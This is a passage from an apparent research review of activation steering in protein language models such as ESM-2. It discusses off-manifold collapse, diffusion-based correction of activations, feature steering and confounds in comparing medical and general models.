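Steering also beat fine-tuning on the example proteins in every case. With ESM2, for instance, fine-tuning reached only 63.6 °C. But these values are other models' predictions from the protein sequences, and nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

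A predictor can give a high score to a useless protein. Researchers can check for this by predicting the protein's three-dimensional structure with ESMFold, which also gives a confidence score. A low score suggests that the protein may not fold properly. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison by measuring how closely the structures of steered proteins resembled those of natural proteins with the desired function.

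Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, steered ESM-2 towards solubility. As they steered more strongly, predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, while ESMFold's confidence fell from 0.66 to 0.32. In one example, the steered model wrote a chain made entirely of glycine, the simplest amino acid, and the predictor rated it 99 percent likely to be soluble.

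They traced the failure to the activations with a score for how typical an activation is:

score = Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is one entry of the activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ are that entry's mean and standard deviation over natural proteins. The sum runs over all 1,280 entries, and Zhang and colleagues averaged it over the positions in the protein. Unsteered proteins scored about 1,226. Strong steering lowered the score to 642, close to the 604 for random strings of amino acids. Steering had moved the activations closer to the natural average, so a test that rejected only activations far from that average would have missed the problem.

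To fix this, they discard finished proteins that score below 1,229. This kept 16 percent of the proteins steered towards solubility, and raised average structural confidence from 0.40 to 0.65 and predicted solubility from 0.40 to 0.49. However, the threshold is almost exactly the average score for unsteered proteins, so the filter would probably reject about half of those too. Some of the gain may come from selecting better-than-average proteins, regardless of the steering.

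Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, tried to repair the activations instead. They trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on activations from natural proteins. To steer a very small version of ESM-2, with eight million parameters, they added a difference-of-means vector to its activations, blended the result with random noise, and used the diffusion model to remove the noise. They aimed to keep the steering effect while returning the activations to the region that natural ones occupy.

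To measure the effect, they steered some proteins up and others down and subtracted one change from the other. In standard deviations of each property among natural proteins, the differences were:

| Property | Weak push (13%), uncorrected | Weak push, corrected | Strong push (64%), uncorrected | Strong push, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrophobicity | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| Charge | 0.0 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
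| Instability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The percentages give the length of the push relative to a typical activation. A weak push had a clear effect only with the correction. The correction also made proteins more hydrophobic (water-repellent), even with no steering. The table subtracts the results of steering in one direction from those of steering in the other, which removes this bias, but a user who wants to change only charge would still get more hydrophobic proteins.

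The correction also restored the activations. The diffusion model's loss, which is lower for more natural activations, was 0.87 without steering, 1.74 after the strongest steering and 0.94 after one correction. But when Hinjos and Urcelay passed the finished proteins back through ESM-2, the corrected ones looked no more natural than the uncorrected ones.

The generation procedure caused most of the structural damage. It replaced a random 10 percent of the amino acids in each of 30 rounds, rewriting about 96 percent of a protein at least once. Even without steering or correction, structural confidence fell from between 0.37 and 0.65 to between 0.23 and 0.32 for all six starting sets. Stronger steering hardly lowered it further, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether gentler generation would preserve the structure. In separate tests, confidence held up when the procedure rewrote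 no more than about 15 percent of the protein.

In these highly specialised models too, a feature that detects a pattern well can fail to produce it. Hinjos and Urcelay chose the sparse autoencoder feature that best detected each of four structural patterns and forced it to a high value. Only the helix, a local coil in the chain, became consistently more common. Forcing up the feature for a pattern called a zinc finger never produced one, although that feature was the best detector of the four.

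Building the concepts into a protein model may work better than searching for them afterwards. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) trained a model with explicit units for known properties. For every property tested, changing its unit moved the property in the intended direction more often than other controllable models did. This is evidence for training a model to be controllable, as with Steerling-8B, but it isn't evidence that specialising in one domain is enough.

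### Why protein results don't transfer to text

Protein models have no obvious general counterpart, because a general language model is unlikely to represent the solubility of an enzyme. The closest is ProLLaMA, a general Llama model trained further on proteins. It responded less to steering than ESM2 and ESM3 did. But it also generates proteins from left to right instead of revising an existing one, so its origin as a general model may not explain the weaker response.

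Some protein properties are also unusually easy to change. A protein's hydrophobicity is the average of fixed values assigned to its amino acids, such as about 3.8 for leucine and −3.9 for lysine. Replacing ten lysines with leucines in a chain of 100 raises the average by 0.77, or 1.7 standard deviations. A steered model can therefore succeed by favouring a few of the 20 amino acids, wherever they appear. This is like scoring a text's cheerfulness by counting the word "happy". Making a clinical explanation more cautious, by contrast, requires choosing among many thousands of tokens while keeping the medical content correct.

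Formulas give the same answer every time and don't need a language model as judge. They make it easier to measure whether steering changed the target concept, but they don't measure whether it left everything else unchanged.

### Other explanations for an advantage

If a medical model turned out to be easier to steer, the reason could be that its test inputs were narrower. Suppose a disease contributes 4 units of variance. On a mixture of web pages, news and clinical notes, other differences might contribute 3,996 units, making the disease's share 0.1 percent. On clinical notes alone, they might contribute 996 units, which would quadruple the share to 0.4 percent without any change to the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving medical and general models the same kind of notes. Comparing a protein model's results with AxBench scores would not avoid it.

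Model size is another possible cause. Protein models with millions of parameters have shorter activation vectors than language models with billions, which leaves fewer dimensions for sampling error. The two models in each medical pair are the same size, but the general model had the advantage at 4 billion parameters and the medical one at 27 billion. Three pairs are too few to tell whether size changes the effect of medical training.

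Steerability may also depend partly on the concept rather than the model. Billa measured A_lin, the share of prompts on which an intermediate activation already favours the correct word, in Gemma-2-2B. These values predicted which concepts would respond to steering in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. All three are general models, so the result doesn't show how much specialised training could change the ranking.

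Medical fine-tuning usually also teaches a model to follow instructions, which can make steering harder. II-Medical-8B differs from Qwen3-8B-Base in both its medical training and its instruction training. A better control would be a second copy of the general model, fine-tuned for just as long on instructions about law or cooking. If the medical copy were easier to steer on diagnoses and the other copy on its own subject, the training domain would be the most likely cause.
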